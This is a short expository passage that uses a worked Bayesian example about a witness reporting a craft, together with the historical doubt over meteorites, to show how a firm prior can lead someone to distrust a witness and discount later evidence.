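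A firm prior can also lead people to discount later evidence by destroying their trust in the witness. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both give a witness a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable witness always reports a craft when there is one and never otherwise, while an unreliable one reports a craft 20 per cent of the time whatever is there. Before the report, the believer puts the chance of a craft at 50 per cent and the sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent. After the witness reports a craft, the believer should raise the chance of a craft to 86 per cent and the chance that the witness is reliable to 71 per cent. The sceptic should raise the chance of a craft only to 0.6 per cent and lower the chance that the witness is reliable to 0.5 per cent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but the witness's next report will hardly affect the sceptic, even if there was a craft and the witness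 is reliable.

Educated people once dismissed reports of meteorites because the science of the day did not allow for stones in space. When two professors described a fall of stones at Weston, Connecticut, President Jefferson reportedly said he found it easier to believe that they were lying. But anyone who distrusted the professors could still examine the stones. Most strange lights leave nothing to examine, so little could change the mind of a sceptic who distrusts the witnesses.
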